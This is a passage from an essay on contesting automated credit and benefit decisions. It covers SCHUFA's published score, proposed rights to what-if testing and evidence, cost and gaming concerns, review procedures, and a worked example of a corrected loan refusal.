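This format would help the applicant whose file contains her namesake's debt. Suppose the namesake paid it off eleven months ago. SCHUFA gives 100 points for a payment problem settled less than a year ago and 264 for a clean record, so the applicant would know that deleting the entry would add exactly 164 points, whatever else her file contained. With the 400 trees, nobody can tell how much a correction would change the score without running the model again. If the debt were still unpaid, SCHUFA would calculate no score and would tell companies only that the applicant had an open payment problem.

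The score does not make the whole decision readable. Banks may also apply their own criteria, such as income, and they choose the score they require. Many companies still use older scores. SCHUFA reported that about 25% of the companies that had bought its industry scores were using the new one, and it expected about half to do so by the end of 2026. The transition runs until the end of 2028. Jäger quotes a consumer adviser, Christine Steffen, who worries that until then people will not know which score a company used.

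The change's effect on accuracy is also hard to judge. Huertas reports SCHUFA's claim that the new score still predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this. Outsiders would need the error rates of both scores to work out how many more or fewer people the new one misjudges. SCHUFA did publish that 83% of people stayed in the same rating class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. If those shares hold for all 68 million people in its database, about 5.4 million people moved down because the agency changed its model.

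### Whether a readable calculation gives a reason

Some people who can see how their credit score was calculated still do not accept the calculation as a reason for it. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints that advice centres received between March and May. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored 695. Another person asked what their home had to do with their finances. Advisers selected especially striking cases, so the report cannot show how common such complaints are.

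In SCHUFA's score, someone who has lived at the same address for eleven years gets 63 points for it and loses all of them by moving. Someone who settled a default two years ago gets 112 points fewer than a person with a clean record. Moving can therefore lower a score by more than half as much as an old default. SCHUFA justifies this statistically, saying that people who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to get into payment difficulties. That may be true in general, but it gives a nurse who moved for a better job no reason to think she has become a worse risk.

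Every predictive rule has this weakness, including the written rule about arrears in the last 24 months. But a lender's staff chose that rule because they thought arrears were a sign of unreliability, and they could defend or change it. SCHUFA is in a similar position once it publishes a criterion under its own name. Critics can argue that counting time at an address penalises young people and those who move for work, and a court or parliament can decide whether the statistical link is a good enough reason to use it. Nobody could have this argument about one of the 2,400 answers in the lender's trees.

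Public criticism may already be having some effect. Several people complained to the advice centres that they lost points for switching to cheaper providers, and vzbv reports that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for this criterion. People who challenged their own records had less success. SCHUFA told one man who asked for a check that his score was correct and could not be changed. Another could get the age of his address corrected only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. A new provision of German data protection law, due to apply from November 2026, sets rules for transparency and data in credit scoring, but vzbv still sees a need for a hardship procedure that considers people's circumstances.

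Readable models deal well with secrecy and complexity, but people still need an easy way to correct their data and someone who can make an exception.

### Evidence that a decision subject can test

*Beyond Explanation*, published in March 2026, proposes rights to evidence that would apply whether or not the model is readable. A decision subject could check that the organisation had processed her data correctly, compare herself with similar people, and run altered versions of her case. She could do this without filing a lawsuit, and the organisation would not have to disclose how the model works.

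A simple what-if test has already exposed discrimination. According to a complaint by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected an older applicant, who was offered an interview after resubmitting the same application with a more recent date of birth. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. Its software applied a fixed age limit, so one test was enough, but detecting discrimination in a learned model could take many more tests.

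Under the proposal, a person would have 30 days to ask for access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision and keep records for three years. Any of these results would give grounds for an appeal:

- a change that should not matter turns a refusal into an approval, or the reverse;
- such a change moves the person by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking;
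- it moves someone close to the threshold by more than 5 points;
- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

The organisation would then have to justify the difference. In the paper's example, an employer's model gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 and rejects her. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71, above the threshold of 0.60.

Some of these results will occur by chance. If each harmless change has a 2% chance of meeting one of the criteria, a person who uses all 50 tests has a 64% chance of finding at least one change that does. This is acceptable if such a finding only leads to a review, as the paper intends, but the finding would be a poor basis for reversing decisions automatically. People will also disagree about which changes are harmless. An employer might say that Maria's graduation year affects the score because it shows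 how recent her training is.

*Beyond Explanation* supports its argument with a survey of 168 legal disputes about algorithms. People who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without it won 1 of 11. By the paper's own account, this difference mostly reflects which cases are pursued, since lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove.

The survey's classification of cases has more serious problems. One researcher did all the coding and, in borderline cases, counted claimants as having evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Claimants who can do that are more likely to win anyway. The survey also counts *Gonzalez v. Google* as a case with full access to the algorithm, although the courts dismissed it on the written complaint, before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The survey's figures therefore provide little support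 for the view that access to evidence helps people win, although that view is plausible.

Two other kinds of evidence would help a reviewer judge how much to trust a score. One is the error rate for similar people. A lender can easily check how many approved borrowers with scores between 0.50 and 0.55 repaid, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Baesens and colleagues list this among the standard problems of credit modelling. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold and count how many repay. If it approved 200 people with scores between 0.47 and 0.50, and 98 repaid, it would know its scores were about right for that group. It would also lose money on the other 102 loans, and some of those borrowers would end up with debts they could not pay.

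Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report how much equally good models disagree about each person. A lender has to train the 100 models only once for each version of its system and can then use them for every applicant, which limits the expense.

Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to much of this evidence. An explanation could include a measure of uncertainty and a way to test how changes would affect the decision, and the right to express a point of view could include submitting new facts. The CJEU has not gone that far, since its 2025 judgment does not let people choose which changes to test.

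### Cost, privacy, gaming and trade secrets

*Beyond Explanation* predicts that few people will use these rights. Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, or 4 for every 100 people with credit records, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. If 4% of 100,000 refused applicants asked for tests at $10 each, the lender would pay $40,000. But people who have just been refused a loan have more reason to ask than the average consumer. If 11.5% asked, the rate at which Medicare Advantage patients appeal, the tests would cost $115,000 and human reviews at $50 each would add $575,000.

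Privacy is a problem mainly when the evidence includes other people's data. A refused applicant might learn a lot from seeing the most similar approved applicant, but in a small town she might recognise that person as a neighbour. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore prefer invented comparison cases to real ones. A lender also has to confirm that the person asking for 80 financial details is the applicant, especially when the dispute is about mistaken identity.

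An applicant could use what-if access to find out which false answers would get her approved. This risk is greater for facts she reports herself than for inputs the lender verifies, such as debts and account history. For fraud detection, where suspects have the most to gain from learning how the model works, *Beyond Explanation* proposes letting only licensed representatives run the tests.

Organisations could cheat too, by running a fairer version of the model during tests. The paper compares this with carmakers' cheating in emissions tests, and proposes unannounced audits and compulsory logs. A regulator could also rerun real decisions from the log through the test system to see whether the scores match.

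The proposed limit of 50 tests per applicant protects complex models better than simple ones. Two applicants working together could copy a secret points table with 80 yes-or-no criteria, because they would need only 81 tests, one for a starting case and one for each criterion. Fifty tests would reveal very little about a model made of 400 decision trees, although a company that paid 1,000 refused applicants for their results would have 50,000 results. Lenders with simple models therefore have the strongest objection to unlimited testing, but they could avoid the problem by publishing their points tables, as SCHUFA did.

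Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge most of these drawbacks. They reply that a right to contest decisions means little without evidence, and that an organisation that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. This seems right for home loans and disability benefits, but less convincing for a €10 phone contract, where access to the data and a new decision after any correction would probably be enough.

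### A review that can change the decision and the system

In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) set out how American agencies should make their decisions open to challenge, drawing on a January 2024 workshop with officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. They called for binding federal standards that would build on a 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

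One recommendation is that a person with a right to contest a decision must be able to present relevant facts that the model leaves out to the reviewer. If the law covers medically necessary care, an agency should not assume that the factors in its software are the only way to show necessity. For example, a patient who lives alone on the third floor could argue that she needs more time in a nursing home, even if the software has no input for stairs.

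Landau and colleagues also want agencies to be able to reproduce every decision, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges it. This requires agencies to keep each version of the model. An agency that used a pretrained tabular model would also have to keep the table of past cases it gave the model. An agency that used a language model whose answers vary from run to run would have to remove that variation or use another system.

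Seeing the case before the model's score seems to make reviewers more independent without necessarily making them more accurate. Many of the physicians and pathologists in the earlier experiments gave their own answer first, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading before seeing an AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Independence is probably worth having when an applicant contests a refusal, because the applicant already has the model's assessment and is asking for another one.

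A reviewer also needs the authority to reverse the decision. Idaho took that authority from its staff when it abolished their reviews of disability budgets. To avoid discouraging reversals, an office could require the same short written reason whether the reviewer upholds a refusal or overturns it.

Finally, successful challenges should lead to corrections for other people. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt led to no such corrections. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies track the number and nature of challenges, and keep the option of abandoning a system that people cannot contest effectively. They regard a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of faults. A low rate is weak evidence that a system works well, because people may not know they can appeal.

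They recommend testing these procedures on real cases before an agency adopts a system, and making sure nobody in the trial ends up worse off than under the old system. They also ask for research on what happens when AI bots flood agencies with comments. People could use the same tools to write appeals, which would help applicants who cannot afford a lawyer but could overwhelm an office with few reviewers.

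### One refused loan under such a review

In the version of the namesake example where deleting the arrears raises the applicant's score only from 0.46 to 0.49, correcting the data is not enough, because the threshold is 0.50. She has signed a contract for a job that starts next month and pays 500 euros more. She sends the lender proof of identity and the contract.

Her proof of identity shows a serious possibility of error, so the lender has to review the case. The lender must now show that the store card is hers, because it relied on the entry and can ask the credit agency for the original agreement. The agreement has the other woman's birth date on it, so the lender deletes the entry.

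The reviewer reads the application, the bank statements and the contract without seeing the score. She notes that the new salary would cover the repayments and that she would approve the loan. Then she opens the rest of the file. The corrected score is 0.49, and 47 of 100 equally good models would approve the applicant. Nearly all of their scores lie between 0.46 and 0.53, so the applicant is a borderline case. The lender approved 200 people with similar scores at random, and 98 of them repaid.

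The contract could change the decision. The applicant has to prove that it is genuine, which a call to the employer can confirm. The reviewer enters the new salary, sets the applicant's time with her employer to zero and gets a score of 0.52. This score is only a rough guide, because the model learned from people who already had their jobs and some new jobs fall through. But the applicant needed an improvement of just over 0.01, and the result agrees with the reviewer's first opinion. The reviewer approves the loan and records the contract as the reason.

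She also reports the mix-up. The lender searches for other credit entries whose birth date doesn't match the applicant's, finds 140 and scores those people again. Twelve now clear the threshold, and none of them had complained.

| Part of the review | Who must do or prove what | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 inputs, with links to their sources | The lender supplies them; the applicant points out errors | Access to data is already a legal right; links to documents helped reviewers in the Los Angeles court experiment |
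| New score from the saved model | The lender shows that it used the right version | Proposed |
| Results from 100 equally good models | The lender trains them without reference to her case | Researchers have measured such disagreement; its use in reviews is a proposal |
| Repayment by people with similar scores | The lender collects the figures | Proposed |
| Case before score | The reviewer records a provisional opinion | Tested on medical images, where it reduced agreement with both right and wrong advice |
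| New facts | The applicant proves them; the reviewer explains what weight they get | Common in appeals; staff at a child-welfare hotline used extra information to resist wrong scores |
| Search for similar errors | The lender corrects other people's files | Proposed |

Without the contract, the applicant would probably have lost, because the lender would have corrected her file and refused her again at 0.49. If she were one of the many people with that score who would repay, no document could prove it. The 100 models would not help either if they shared a mistake, which is quite possible because they were trained on the same past loans.

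The review could also miss an error in an input that she cannot check, such as the six-month trend in her balance. It would probably not reveal that the model treats women or migrants unfairly, since detecting that usually takes tests on many people. The search for mismatched birth dates would miss anyone whose file contained a different kind of mistake. To find those people, the lender would have to review a random sample of uncontested refusals.
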